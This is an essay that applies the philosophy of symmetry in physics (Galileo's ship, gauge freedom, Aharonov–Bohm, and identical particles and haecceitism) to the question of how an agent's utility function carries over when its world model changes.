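In a 1632 dialogue, Galileo asks the reader to imagine being shut in the main cabin of a large ship with some butterflies, a bowl of fish, and a bottle that drips into a vessel below it. While the ship stands still, the butterflies fly equally fast in every direction and the drops land in the vessel. The same happens when the ship moves at any steady speed in a straight line, so nobody in the cabin can tell whether it is moving unless they open a window.

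Many philosophers think that states related by a symmetry are one state described in two ways. If so, it is puzzling that a symmetry can have effects we observe. Greaves and Wallace (2011) point out in *Empirical consequences of symmetries* that a transformation can be a symmetry of a part of the world without being a symmetry of the whole. If we add the same velocity to a ship, the sea and the shore, all distances and relative speeds stay the same. If we add it only to the ship, the ship's cabin looks the same from inside, but the ship now moves relative to the shore.

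Philosophers say that a symmetry has direct empirical significance if some transformation of the world meets two conditions. Henrique Gomes (2021), in *The role of representational conventions in assessing the empirical significance of symmetries*, calls them Subsystem Invariance and Global Variance:

- The transformation is a symmetry of the part, so nothing changes as seen from inside it.
- The world as a whole ends up in an observably different state.

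### Two boats and two fleets

The literature on direct empirical significance doesn't discuss utility functions, but we can see why the concept matters for them by counting states. Suppose two boats sail around Antarctica along the same line of latitude, at the same speed, each heading east or west. They collide if they head in opposite directions, but never meet if they head in the same one. If we ignore the slight effects of the Earth's rotation and the curved route, the crews below deck can't tell which way they are going.

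There are four states, which we can write as EE, EW, WE and WW, with the first boat's heading first. How many situations an agent recognises depends on which changes it treats as no change at all:

| Treated as no change | Situations left | What an agent can still prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | EE, EW, WE and WW | Anything, including that the first boat heads east |
| Reversing both boats together | Same heading; opposite headings | That the boats don't collide |
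| Reversing either boat alone | One | Nothing |

Let U be 1 if the boats head the same way and 0 if they collide. Reversing both boats leaves U unchanged, so the agent can merge EE with WW, and EW with WE, without losing any information about U. But if the agent also treats reversing one boat as no change, all four states merge into one, which can have only one value. Averaging U over the orbit gives 1/2 whatever the boats do, so the agent no longer has any reason to turn one of them around.

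This mistake is easy to make because no test inside a boat's cabin could show its crew that the boat had been reversed. The mistake also gets worse as the number of boats grows. Ten boats have 1,024 possible states. Treating a joint reversal as no change leaves 512 distinct states, but treating each boat's reversal as no change still leaves only one.

Physicists can make the same mistake with quantities that vary continuously. In *Why Gauge?* (2013), Carlo Rovelli imagines a fleet of spaceships that can measure only their distances from one another, and a second fleet that approaches from far away. *Gauging the Boundary in Field-space* (2019) counts the variables. If each fleet has N ships in a line, the N − 1 gaps between neighboring ships describe everything about the fleet that doesn't depend on an outside reference point. Two fleets of five ships, described separately, have eight gaps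 in total. A single line of all ten ships has nine, because it includes the gap between the fleets.

Gomes (2020), in *Holism as the empirical significance of symmetries*, counts the redundant quantities for a group of red particles and a group of green ones in three dimensions. Describing each group only by the distances within it discards six numbers, the coordinates of the two groups' centres. Only the three that locate the common centre of all the particles are redundant. The other three give the position of the greens relative to the reds, and without them we can't tell whether the two centres are five feet apart or ten.

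Rovelli (2020), in *Gauge Is More Than Mathematical Redundancy*, extends the point to fields. When we split a system in two, the invariant quantities of the parts contain less information than those of the whole, because they omit relations between the parts. Quantities that seem redundant within one part are "handles" by which it couples to another. According to *Symmetry Breaking through Superselection by Boundary Conditions* (2026), the same is true of superconductors. We can distinguish the directions in which a system breaks a symmetry only by comparing it with another that breaks the same symmetry, as with Kant's lone hand.

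### The dispute over local symmetries

A boost, which adds the same velocity to everything, is a global symmetry because it acts the same way everywhere. A local symmetry, such as a diffeomorphism or a gauge transformation of the electromagnetic potential, can act differently from place to place. If local symmetries could never have direct empirical significance, it would be safe to remove them from each part of a model separately.

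Kosso argues in *The Empirical Status of Symmetries in Physics* that we observe global symmetries directly but have only indirect evidence for local ones. Brading and Brown (2003) broadly agree with this approach in *Are gauge symmetry transformations observable?*, but think Kosso and others misread a set of examples by the physicist Gerard 't Hooft.

In one of these examples, an experimenter splits a beam of electrons, sends the halves along an upper and a lower path, and recombines them at a fluorescent screen, where they form an interference pattern. The experimenter can insert a device that shifts the phase of the upper half by 180 degrees, turning the crests of the electron wave into troughs. No measurement on the upper half alone would reveal the device, but the pattern on the screen changes. The upper half seems to correspond to the ship, and the lower half to the shore.

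Brading and Brown deny that a local symmetry explains this. Suppose we apply a gauge transformation only to the upper half of the beam. If the potential stays continuous at the border between the halves, we have performed a local gauge transformation of the entire system, which has no observable effect. If the potential jumps there, the relative phase of the halves is undefined. They also object to treating half a beam as a system in its own right, since even a single electron takes both paths.

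Greaves and Wallace reply that only the states, not the transformations, have to match at the border. The electron wave is zero between the two paths, and shifting the phase of zero leaves it at zero. A constant shift above and no shift below therefore fit together without a jump, even though the combination isn't a symmetry of the whole. They also think we should divide the world into systems in whichever way is most helpful. Physicists can treat even the neutrinos passing through someone's body as a nearly isolated system.

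They also object to the traditional view on logical grounds. Every global symmetry in a theory with local symmetries is a special case of a local one, so it can't be true that all global symmetries have direct empirical significance and no local ones do. They instead single out what they call interior symmetries. A symmetry of a part is interior if applying it to that part and leaving the rest unchanged is always a symmetry of the whole. Interior symmetries can't have direct empirical significance. The diffeomorphisms in the hole argument are interior, with the hole as the part.

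Faraday's cage is a harder case. Michael Faraday went into a large cube, had it electrically charged, and found that his lighted candles and electrometers showed no effect. Charging the cage raises the electric potential inside it, and such a shift is also a symmetry. But the charge on the cage is a real change to the surroundings, whereas a ship can change its velocity without changing the shore. Greaves and Wallace instead compare the cage to Einstein's elevator. People in a freely falling elevator can't tell whether they are falling or drifting in empty space, although a planet is pulling on them only if they are falling.

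In *Abandoning Galileo's Ship*, Murgueitio Ramírez and Teh (2020) observe that the debate has largely overlooked cases of this second kind. It is difficult to say which changes to the surroundings count. Rearranging the beach would also make the world different while leaving the cabin as it was, but Gomes remarks that this has little to do with symmetry. Gomes therefore considers only changes that alter the relations between the part and its surroundings while leaving each as it was.

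Under that restriction, Gomes accepts that gauge symmetries can have direct significance, but only the "rigid" ones, which can be specified with finitely many numbers, such as the three components of a velocity. A "malleable" transformation needs a value at every point. For electromagnetism in a universe with no charged matter and no holes in its space, Gomes finds no cases of direct significance. They appear when each region contains matter but the border between them doesn't, as in the two halves of 't Hooft's beam.

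An agent can act sensibly without settling this dispute, because everyone involved accepts that the pattern on the screen changes. They disagree about whether to attribute the change to a local symmetry. If the agent wants a bright stripe at a certain point on the screen, it should treat a phase shift in one half of the beam as a change.

### When a symmetry counts as gauge

The same transformation can be redundant in one use of a theory and not in another. Sean Gryb (2025), in *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time*, illustrates this with a single free particle, which moves in a straight line at constant velocity. Shifts and boosts can turn any such motion into any other. If they always just redescribed the same motion, all these motions would be the same and the theory would have no content. But it is a good theory of how Galileo's ship moves past the shore.

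Gryb proposes four requirements for the quantities that a theory treats as observable. Their present values must determine their future values, and no other quantity may affect how they change. They must be sufficient to represent the phenomena we are studying, and none of them may be superfluous. A gauge symmetry is then a transformation that leaves all of these quantities unchanged. With the cabin windows closed, the ship's velocity is superfluous, so boosts are gauge symmetries. With the windows open, the theory must include the velocity to represent the passing shore.

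Henri Poincaré gave a similar example, in which thick clouds permanently hide the stars. To predict what their instruments will show, people below need to know how fast the Earth is spinning but not which way it is facing.

This approach makes sense for a theory meant to describe certain observations, but it would be risky as a rule for utility functions. Passengers in a closed cabin can predict how the butterflies will fly without knowing the ship's velocity, but they still have good reason to care whether the ship is heading for rocks.

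Gryb also discusses a change of scale. Making a planet's orbit four times as wide and its year eight times as long gives another motion that Newton's laws permit. In the solar system this isn't a gauge symmetry, because the stars and the other planets provide independent rulers and clocks. An agent that wants the Earth to stay warm should therefore take the size of its orbit into account. Gryb argues that a similar rescaling of the whole universe is gauge, since every ruler would grow too.

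### A rule for utility functions, and its limits

The example of the boats suggests a working rule that the agent should remove differences made by a symmetry of the whole world but keep those made by a symmetry of only a part. One can test a transformation of a part by applying it there, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the result is a symmetry of the whole. Reversing one boat fails this test. An interior symmetry passes, so the agent may remove the differences it makes.

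The rule depends on the assumption that states related by a symmetry of the whole world are the same situation. Greaves and Wallace assume this too, though they note that readers who disagree can substitute "experimentally indistinguishable". Someone who thinks a world and its mirror image are two different possibilities, and prefers one, has no reason to follow the rule in that case.

Symmetries of a part are also only approximate, because no part is completely isolated. A planet in the Andromeda galaxy has a tiny gravitational effect on your body, and a satellite navigation device in Galileo's cabin would reveal the ship's motion at once. Some of these symmetries stop holding after a while. Gomes points out that if the ship is a distance d from the shore, we can only use boosts up to about d/t over a time t. For a ship 10 km out, an extra 5 km/h towards the land makes no difference in the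 cabin for the first hour, but it does after two hours.

It is hardest to know whether the model covers everything. David Wallace notes, in a passage that Gomes quotes, that observers and their instruments are usually outside it. Wallace recommends theories in which we can treat any model as an isolated part of a larger model, with the same symmetries. Gryb agrees that this is useful in practice, because nobody can be sure of having included all the matter in the universe, but denies that it has to hold. In general relativity, an isolated black hole has approximate boost symmetry even if the universe around it is closed and has no such symmetry. So a symmetry of every part we have examined may not be a symmetry of the whole.

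When in doubt, an agent should assume that its model covers only part of the world, because wrongly assuming this does less harm than wrongly assuming that the model covers everything. Suppose the agent knows of only one boat and has no preference between east and west. If it keeps the heading in its model and gives both headings the same value, it uses a little extra memory. If it later discovers a second boat, it can start to care whether the headings match. If it had deleted the heading, it would first have to notice that something was missing and then rebuild that part of its model.

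There may also be signs that a model is incomplete, such as instructions from someone the model doesn't contain. The agent in the symmetric corridor is in this position, because its model omits both the programmer and the door. Reflecting the corridor while leaving the programmer and the door in place isn't a symmetry of the whole world, so the agent shouldn't merge the two ends.

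## Quotients, gauge fixing and sophistication as ways to remove the ambiguity

Suppose an agent has established that a symmetry applies to the whole world and changes only how the agent describes it. If its utility function gives symmetric descriptions different values, the agent has to change how it treats those descriptions. It can merge them into a single state (a quotient), choose one by convention (gauge fixing), or keep them all and count them as the same situation (sophistication). Physicists use all three in electromagnetism. The literature on them is about theories rather than goals, but their effects on a utility function follow from the definitions.

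### The potential and the field

Physicists often describe electric and magnetic fields by means of a potential A, which has four components at each point of space and time. The field F consists of differences between the potential's rates of change:

F_ij = ∂_i A_j − ∂_j A_i,

where i and j run over the four directions (three of space and one of time) and ∂_i is the rate of change in direction i. Now take any smooth function χ and replace A with A + grad χ, so that each component A_i becomes A_i + ∂_i χ. This adds ∂_i ∂_j χ − ∂_j ∂_i χ to the field, which is zero because the order of the two derivatives doesn't matter. Chen (2024), in *Symmetries as Isomorphisms*, explains that potentials related in this way lead to the same physical predictions. This is the gauge freedom of electromagnetism. The surveyor could only move the zero point for all heights at once, but χ can vary from place to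 place and from moment to moment.

A ring of four points shows what this does to a utility function. Each of the links 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 4→1 has a number, the potential added up along that link. A gauge change assigns a number χ to each point, and adds to every link the χ at its end minus the χ at its start. Suppose the four link numbers are 2, 0, 0 and 1. If χ is 0 at point 1 and −2 at the other points, they become 0, 0, 0 and 3. The total around the ring is still 3, and no gauge change can alter it, because each χ enters the total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

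Let the utility function U be the potential on link 1→2. U is 2 in the first description and 0 in the second, and another choice of χ would make it a million, so the agent could appear to improve the world by changing its notation. An orbit average doesn't help, because U takes every real value within each orbit. Each gauge change only adds a constant to U. That was harmless for the agent on the endless line, where the positions were different places, but here it gives a single situation many values. The agent can't rank two situations until it knows which descriptions to compare.

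### Merging the descriptions

On the ring, two sets of potentials belong to the same orbit exactly when they have the same total, so the quotient has one state for each possible total. The agent can want the total to be large, small or exactly 3, but it can't want anything about link 1→2 alone, because the quotient has no such quantity. In general, a quotient fully preserves any invariant utility function, but other utility functions are not defined on it.

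We should merge states of the whole world, not the things in it. Bradley and Weatherall (2025), in *We Have Never Been Sophisticated*, discuss symplectic reduction, which merges points in a space where each point represents a complete configuration of a system. They argue that it would be absurd to do the same to the points of space and time, because we need to represent different locations as different even when they are structurally alike. With the lamps in the four identical rooms, merging symmetric arrangements does no harm, but merging the rooms would leave a single room with nothing opposite it.

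We often build a quotient by listing invariant quantities and rewriting the theory in terms of them. Dewar (2019), in *Sophistication about Symmetries*, calls this reduction and sets conditions for it. The list must be complete, meaning that any two states that agree on every listed quantity are related by a symmetry. The new laws must also allow exactly the combinations of these quantities that the old laws allowed. For electromagnetism, the obvious choice is the field F, which is complete in a space without holes but can be incomplete in a space with a hole.

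### What the local field leaves out

In 1959 Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm described an experiment that shows why this matters. As in 't Hooft's example, the two halves of an electron beam recombine at a screen, but here they pass on opposite sides of a long, thin coil. A current in the coil creates a magnetic field inside it but almost none outside, where the electrons travel. Experiments have confirmed that changing the current still shifts the interference pattern on the screen.

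We can model the experiment with the ring by passing the coil through its middle and sending the electrons from point 1 to point 3. In suitable units, the potential along a route is the phase that the electron wave gains on it. With potentials of 2, 0, 0 and 1, the route through point 2 gives a phase of 2. The route through point 4 runs against the direction of the links, so it gives −1, and the difference is 3. After the gauge change, the phases are 0 and −3, so the difference is still 3. This difference is the total around the ring, and it equals the magnetic flux through the coil. Since 3 is close to π, the bright stripes end up almost where the dark ones were when the current was off. The pattern repeats whenever the total grows by 2π, so only the total up to multiples of 2π matters, which physicists call the holonomy.

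If the current is off, all four potentials can be zero. The field along the electrons' paths is zero whether the current is on or off, but no gauge change turns a total of 3 into a total of 0. An agent that kept only this local field would merge two states with different patterns. If it wanted a bright stripe at a certain spot, it would see no reason to touch the switch. This resembles the mistake of treating each boat's heading as redundant, but here the cause is an incomplete list of invariants.

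The agent can complete the list in two obvious ways. It can extend its model to include the field inside the coil, which determines the pattern, but then it has to accept that this field affects electrons that never pass through it. Or it can add the holonomies, which together form a complete list. Dewar regards it as an open question whether anyone can write equations that permit exactly the right combinations of holonomies. A holonomy also belongs to a whole loop and not to any point on it, so a utility function that sums the values of many small regions would miss it.

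### Choosing one description

In gauge fixing, a rule selects one representative from each orbit. On the ring, we could require the first three potentials to be zero, which puts the whole total on the last link. Each situation then has only one description, and the agent can no longer raise its utility by changing its notation. But if U is the potential on link 1→2, the rule determines what the agent wants. Let T be the total:

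| Convention | The four potentials | U | What the agent wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the last link | 0, 0, 0, T | 0 | Nothing |
| Everything on the first link | T, 0, 0, 0 | T | A larger total |
| Equal shares | T/4 on each link | T/4 | A larger total |
| Unequal signs | −T, 2T, 0, 0 | −T | A smaller total |

All four of these utility functions depend only on T, so they are invariant, and the invariance test can't detect that a convention has become a value. The test has to come before gauge fixing, when U still fails it.

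The person who chose the convention may only have wanted easier equations. *Making Symmetry Explicit* (Gomes, 2026) gives the example of the Lorenz condition, which physicists often impose because it turns the equations for the potential into simple wave equations. We can check for a hidden value by repeating the calculation with another convention. If the agent's choice changes, the convention was influencing its goal. If U was already invariant, every convention gives the same answer and the agent can use whichever is easiest.

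Sometimes the convention refers to something the programmer cares about. Suppose an agent has to keep the casing of a machine within 50 volts of the ground. It can set the ground to zero volts, which is a form of gauge fixing, and then read the casing's voltage directly. The goal is invariant because it depends only on the voltage difference between the casing and the ground.

### When no single convention works

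In many theories, no convention works smoothly for every state. Gomes notes that a gauge condition generally picks out a single representative only within a limited range of states, called a Gribov region, because the shape of the space of orbits rules out a global choice. Vladimir Gribov discovered the problem in 1978 in theories like those that describe the nuclear forces.

A rod on a table has the same kind of obstruction. Its two ends are identical, and we describe its position by drawing an arrow along it. Each position has two possible arrows, and a symmetry exchanges them. We want a rule that chooses one arrow for each position and turns the arrow only slightly when the rod turns slightly. If the rod starts east–west with the arrow pointing east and we slowly turn it by 180 degrees, the rod returns to its original position, but the arrow now points west. The rule would have to choose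 both arrows for the same position, so no such rule exists.

We can still choose one arrow for every position if we let the rule jump somewhere. For example, we could take the arrow whose angle, measured anticlockwise from east, is at least 0 and less than 180 degrees. Suppose the agent's utility is this angle divided by 180. With the arrow at 1 degree, the utility is about 0.006. If the agent turns the rod clockwise by two degrees, the rule switches to the other arrow, at 179 degrees, and the utility rises to about 0.994. The agent might put great effort into this tiny turn, although it changes nothing important about the rod.

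We can replace the single convention with several overlapping ones, just as an atlas covers the Earth with several maps. The utility function must then give the same values wherever two conventions overlap. A goal such as having the rod close to north–south satisfies this condition, because its utility is the same whichever arrow we draw.

### A world of gloves

Dewar compares reduction with sophistication in a world that contains only gloves. Every glove is left or right, and none is both. If we exchange "left" and "right" throughout, any permitted world becomes another permitted world. To reduce this theory, Dewar removes the two words and keeps only a relation of matching, which holds between gloves of the same handedness. (A pair to wear therefore consists of two gloves that don't match.) The reduced theory has four laws:

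- Every glove matches itself.
- If x matches y, then y matches x.
- If x matches y and y matches z, then x matches z.
- If x doesn't match y and y doesn't match z, then x matches z.

The last law ensures that there are at most two kinds of glove.

Now take a world with two left gloves and one right one. The exchange turns it into a world with one left glove and two right ones. In the reduced theory these are the same world, in which two gloves match each other and the third matches neither. We can compare how three goals fare in worlds with three gloves:

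| Gloves | Right gloves | Matching pairs | Pairs to wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two left, one right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One left, two right | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Three left | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Three right | 3 | 3 | 0 |

An agent that wants more right gloves loses its goal, because the reduced theory merges a world worth 1 with a world worth 2. Averaging the two values would give 3/2 in every row, so the agent would be indifferent between all four worlds. The reduction does not change the goals of having more matching pairs or more pairs to wear.

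Bradley and Weatherall deny that the symmetry alone makes "left" and "right" redundant. The words may already have established meanings in the language around the theory. Someone who agrees with Kant about the lone hand may think that a lone glove has a handedness too, and the reduced theory can't express this. So whether to reduce depends on what we want the theory to express, which for an agent includes whatever its utility function is about.

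### Keeping the labels

With sophistication, we keep the words "left" and "right" but deny any fact about which kind of glove in one world is the same as a given kind in another. Dewar gives every world its own set of two kinds, and "left" can stand for either. A sentence has a definite truth value only if it is true on both readings or false on both. In our example, "Two gloves are of one kind and one is of the other" is definitely true, but "there are more left gloves than right ones" has no definite truth value.

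We can apply the same rule to a utility function by calculating it on both readings and accepting the result only if the two values agree. The number of right gloves is 1 on one reading and 2 on the other, so the agent has to reject that utility function. Sophistication therefore accepts exactly the same utility functions as a quotient, and it doesn't let the agent keep the goal of having more right gloves.

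Dewar thinks a sophisticated theory is also usually easier to find than a reduced one, and that it preserves some explanations. Suppose glove x matches glove y, and y matches z. With "left" and "right" available, we can explain why x matches z, because all three gloves have the same handedness. The reduced theory has to add a law saying that matching carries over in this way. Similarly, if we define the magnetic field in terms of the potential, it follows mathematically that field lines never begin or end, whereas if we start with the field, we have to assume that they don't.

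An agent that learns its model from data and estimates each match separately may conclude that x matches y and y matches z but x doesn't match z. No assignment of left and right fits these estimates, so the number of pairs to wear is undefined. An agent that gives each glove a label and works out the matches from the labels can't make this mistake. The labels also help if the agent later discovers a hand, because it can then decide which kind to call "right".

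For electromagnetism, the usual sophisticated version is a principal bundle. Chen describes the simplest one as a circle attached to every point of space and time, together with a "connection" that specifies how positions on neighbouring circles line up. A gauge change rotates each circle by its own angle and adjusts the connection to match. Since no position on a circle is special, the result has the same structure as before. If we follow the connection around a loop, we may return to a different position on the original circle, and the angle between the two positions gives the holonomy. This version therefore includes the information that the local field omitted in the Aharonov–Bohm experiment.

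### Is sophistication too easy?

The gloves with their own kinds and the circles with their connection are examples of what Dewar calls internal sophistication, in which we construct a new kind of model. In external sophistication, we keep the old models and declare that the symmetric ones are isomorphic. This is much easier, but critics object that it is too easy because, as Bradley and Weatherall describe the complaint, we stipulate which maps preserve the structure without explaining what that structure is. Dewar concedes that it is often unclear what kind of structure such a declaration leaves us with. Bradley and Weatherall are less worried, because mathematicians routinely define a new kind of object by specifying which maps preserve it.

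Gomes (2022), in *Same-diff?*, raises the more practical concern that even if we agree on which quantities are invariant, we may not know how to specify a particular possibility using only those quantities. On the ring, the declaration alone is enough to reject the potential on link 1→2 as a goal. But to write a better utility function, the designer has to discover that the total stays the same, and for a complicated model, finding such a quantity may be most of the work.

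Bradley and Weatherall also doubt that internal sophistication differs from reduction in any important way. In physics, both treatments amount to building new models in which states related by a symmetry are equivalent. The difference looks clear in the gloves example because reduction replaces the axioms while sophistication keeps and reinterprets them, but physicists don't normally write field theories as axioms in formal logic. The version with circles has less structure than the version based on F, because it has an extra symmetry, which rotates every circle by the same angle. So if the F version counts as reduced, the version with circles should count as more reduced. They recommend dropping the distinction and choosing a formulation that suits the purpose.

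March and Read (2025), in *What is this sophistication thing anyway?*, try to save the distinction between reduction and sophistication by defining both as relations among two theories, a map between them and a set of symmetries. In reduction, the map sends models related by a symmetry to the same model, while in sophistication it sends them to separate but isomorphic models. Bradley and Weatherall reply that whether a theory's symmetries are problematic doesn't depend on which other theory we compare it with. This reply seems weaker for an agent that is changing its world model, because the agent's problem already involves two models and a map between them. How the agent treats the symmetries affects what it can do with its model afterwards, but not which goals survive.

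### Comparing worlds and joining regions

Gomes asks when physicists can ignore a symmetry and when they have to deal with it explicitly. Standard textbooks that use potentials discuss gauge changes constantly, while those that use bundles rarely need to. To explain this difference, Gomes proposes that physicists can ignore a symmetry if it is an automorphism of everything the formalism holds fixed and the task involves only one model at a time.

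An ordinary globe meets both conditions. Rotating it doesn't change the geography, and nobody worries about its gauge freedom. But to compare a globe of today's continents with one of the supercontinent Pangaea, we have to decide which point on one corresponds to which point on the other, and merging all the rotated versions of each globe doesn't settle that.

The example is relevant to utility functions because they are meant to compare different situations. An agent that wants as much dry land as possible can measure the land on each globe separately, but an agent that wants to keep a particular spot dry needs a rule for finding that spot on every globe it considers. It also needs such a rule when it is uncertain, because it has to average the value of "the same spot" over many possible worlds. Gomes makes a parallel point about quantum gravity, where the expected curvature at a point is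 an average over many possible geometries.

We also need to treat symmetries explicitly when we join regions. If we cut the ring at points 1 and 3, one half contains links 1→2 and 2→3, and the other contains the remaining two. A gauge change can set both potentials in either half to zero, so each half has only one state in its quotient. These two states don't determine the total around the ring when we rejoin the halves. To recover it, we need to know how the values of χ at the two cuts in one half relate to those in the other. Gomes argues that any method of joining regions has to supply this information, whether through extra variables at the boundary or through a convention that relates the two sides.

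### Costs and uses

For an agent's utility function, the treatments compare as follows:

| Treatment | Effect on the utility function | Main cost | Most suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient | Preserves it if it is invariant; otherwise leaves it undefined | Requires a complete list of invariants, and discards what the agent would need to join its model to another | The model covers everything relevant and its invariants are known |
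| Gauge fixing | Makes any utility function invariant | The convention can change the goal, and may fail or jump for some states | The utility function is already invariant, or refers to a physical standard such as the ground |
| Sophistication | Accepts it only if it is invariant | The model stays large, and the agent has to check every new goal | The model may grow, or the agent will have to join it to others |

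An agent can combine these treatments. On the ring, it could store all four potentials, accept only goals that depend on their total, and set three of the potentials to zero when it needs to calculate. This would keep the calculation simple and preserve the information the agent needs to connect the ring to something else. If its original goal was the potential on link 1→2, however, the agent can't use any of these treatments to find out what the programmer meant. The programmer might have wanted a larger flux, a smaller one, or a certain voltage relative to an object that the model leaves out, so the agent should ask before it replaces the goal.

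## Preferences that name one of several identical things

A goal can name an individual, such as a particular electron or a particular child. If the world contains something else exactly like that individual, swapping the two may be a symmetry, in which case the goal has competing translations. The clearest examples come from physics, because particles of the same kind have the same mass, charge and other intrinsic properties.

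### Two particles in two boxes

Suppose that two particles, 1 and 2, can each be in a left box or a right box. (The boxes stand for any two states a particle can be in.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* (2000) explains how physicists count the arrangements. Classical physics has four, because having 1 on the left and 2 on the right differs from having 2 on the left and 1 on the right. In quantum physics, exchanging the particles doesn't produce a new arrangement. That leaves three arrangements for bosons, such as photons. Fermions, such as electrons, can't share a state, so they have only one. If the arrangements are equally likely, the chance of finding both particles in the same box depends on the kind of particle:

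| Particles | Arrangements | Chance that both are in the same box |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable | 4 | 1/2 |
| Bosons | 3 | 2/3 |
| Fermions | 1 | 0 |

Let the utility function U be 1 if particle 1 is on the left and 0 otherwise. This is a coherent goal in the classical model, though it isn't invariant under swapping the particles. If the agent adopts the model for bosons, the two arrangements with one particle in each box, which have utilities 1 and 0, become a single state. The orbit average gives this state a utility of 1/2. It gives 1 if both particles are on the left and 0 if neither is, so the averaged utility is half the number of particles on the left. An agent that originally cared about particle 1 would now care equally about both, which may not be what its programmer intended.

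An invariant goal carries over to the new model, but the agent may have to act differently. Suppose it wants both particles in the same box, and can either let them settle at random or take a guaranteed outcome worth 0.6. In the classical model, letting them settle is worth 1/2, so the agent should take the guaranteed outcome. If the particles are bosons, letting them settle is worth 2/3 and is the better choice.

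### Are the particles individuals?

Quantum theory's Indistinguishability Postulate says that no observation at any time can reveal whether two particles of the same kind have traded places. Physicists therefore treat "the number of particles on the left" as a physical quantity, but not "whether particle 1 is on the left". The mathematician Hermann Weyl compared electrons to identical twins, Mike and Ike, neither of whom can keep his identity, and concluded that "one cannot demand an alibi of an electron". If Weyl is right, "particle 1" never named anything, and the agent's original goal was a mistake.

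The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons for doubting that the counting establishes this. First, we can get the classical probabilities without treating the particles as individuals, by recording only how many particles are in each box and giving the mixed arrangement, with one particle in each box, twice the weight of the others. Second, we can get the quantum probabilities even if the particles are individuals. The two labelled versions of the mixed arrangement can combine with a plus sign or a minus sign. A system that starts in a state of one type stays in that type, so only one of the two combinations is available to it. This could be why the mixed arrangement has half its classical weight.

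On the standard view, two electrons in a joint state share all their properties, including their relations to each other, so if they are individuals, that has to be a basic fact with no further explanation. Dewar describes an alternative in which we identify particles by their physical properties instead of by labels. We can then easily tell the particle on the left from the particle on the right.

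A utility function can also refer to particles in this way, since "the particle on the left should stay there" doesn't depend on the labels. But such a description may stop working when things move. An agent can watch where each of two identical coins goes, so "the coin that was in the left pocket at noon" still identifies a coin in the evening. Quantum particles have no definite paths to follow, so after two electrons have come close together, nobody can say which was originally on the left.

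### Worlds that differ only in who is who

Philosophers ask the same question about people and whole worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haecceitism* (2015) describes a history exactly like the actual one, except that you never exist and someone called Double has all your characteristics and lives your life. Haecceitists hold that worlds can differ in this way, and anti-haecceitists deny it. The name comes from "haecceity", the property of being a particular individual.

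A qualitative fact is one we can state without naming a particular individual. "There are four red objects" is qualitative, but "Napoleon escapes from Elba" isn't. Anti-haecceitists hold that two possible worlds with the same qualitative facts are the same world.

If they are right, a preference for your own existence over Double's is a preference between a situation and itself, whereas haecceitists think it concerns a real difference, even though no one could observe it. David Lewis proposed a compromise in which a single world can represent several possibilities. For example, the actual life of a second-born twin can also represent a way the firstborn's life could have gone. An agent that accepted this would have to assign values to possibilities rather than to worlds in order to express a preference about which twin is born first.

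### Does haecceitism rule out determinism?

Haecceitism has an awkward consequence, similar to the one that the hole argument draws from manifold substantivalism. Alexander Roberts (2026), in *Speaking for Haecceitists*, illustrates it with a collision that creates two exactly similar particles, *a* and *b*, which fly off along slightly different paths. (This is a different Roberts from the one who doubts Leibniz equivalence.) It seems that *a* and *b* could have exchanged paths with everything else staying the same. But that leads to an argument against determinism:

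1. There is a possible world with the same qualitative facts as ours, and the same history up to the collision, in which *a* and *b* have exchanged paths.
2. The laws of physics are qualitative. They don't mention *a* or *b*, so they hold in both worlds.
3. Whatever is compatible with the laws is physically possible.
4. Therefore the past and the laws don't determine which path *a* takes, and determinism is false.

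The conclusion seems too easy to reach, since we haven't looked at any physics. One way to avoid it is to adopt anti-haecceitism, but then *a* couldn't have taken the other path in those circumstances, and it is hard to see why not. A popular alternative is to say that the past determines only the qualitative facts, though this implies that the past and the laws did not determine that you in particular would exist.

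Roberts instead rejects the third step. Suppose a scientist sees *a* take the upper path. We would say that if the scientist had arrived a nanosecond later, they would still have seen *a* take that path. Haecceitists agree, even though they believe in a possible world where the scientist arrives a nanosecond later and *b* takes the upper path. So when we talk about what could have happened, we must hold fixed which individual plays which role. Roberts calls a proposition that fixes this a "world selector", because it is compatible with exactly one world from each group of qualitatively identical worlds. If "physically possible" also involves a world selector, at most one of the two outcomes of the collision is physically possible, and determinism can still be true.

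This reply makes haecceitism compatible with determinism, but mainly by reinterpreting the word "possible". Nobody could use a world selector to predict which particle will take the upper path. Roberts also accepts that physics has to supply qualitative determinism first, and that full determinism follows only when we add the selector.

A world selector resembles gauge fixing because it chooses one representative from each orbit. Roberts doesn't apply this idea to utility functions, but suppose an agent wants *a* to take the upper path. A collision that sends one particle along each path is then worth 1 under one selector and 0 under another. Roberts thinks it is usually vague which selector we have in mind, so the agent can't find out from ordinary language which value is correct.

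### When a symmetry breaks

Anti-haecceitism has difficulties of its own. Murphy (2025), in *Haecceitism and Symmetry-Breaking*, begins with a world that contains only two identical spheres, Castor and Pollux, which are a foot apart and exist for one second. Anti-haecceitists can accept that this world contains two spheres with the same qualities. In one variation of it, Castor lasts for two seconds instead of one, and in another, Pollux does. The two variations have the same qualitative facts, so anti-haecceitists have to count them as one possibility.

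Murphy gives two arguments that they are, one about time and one about causal powers. First, all three worlds have the same history for the first half-second. If that history could continue with both spheres vanishing together, it seems it could also continue with either one outlasting the other. Second, suppose each sphere has its own tendency to vanish at random, and neither influences the other. Then either could have lasted longer, and these are two separate ways for things to turn out.

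To put numbers on the second argument, suppose each sphere independently has a 1/2 chance of surviving the first second. Then both survive with probability 1/4, neither does with probability 1/4, and exactly one does with probability 1/2. A haecceitist can explain the 1/2 as a 1/4 chance that only Castor survives plus a 1/4 chance that only Pollux does. An anti-haecceitist can accept the same probabilities, as with the classical particles, but has to assign 1/2 to a single outcome.

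Anti-haecceitists could reply that there is no determinate fact about which sphere lasts longer. Murphy thinks this is credible only if we deny that there could determinately be material things at all. If there is determinately a sphere in front of you, then surely some particular sphere is determinately in front of you. Anti-haecceitists could also reply that a world with one longer-lasting sphere would have to contain spheres other than Castor and Pollux. Murphy finds significant drawbacks in every reply, and thinks that whether they are worth accepting depends on one's views about material things, time and causation.

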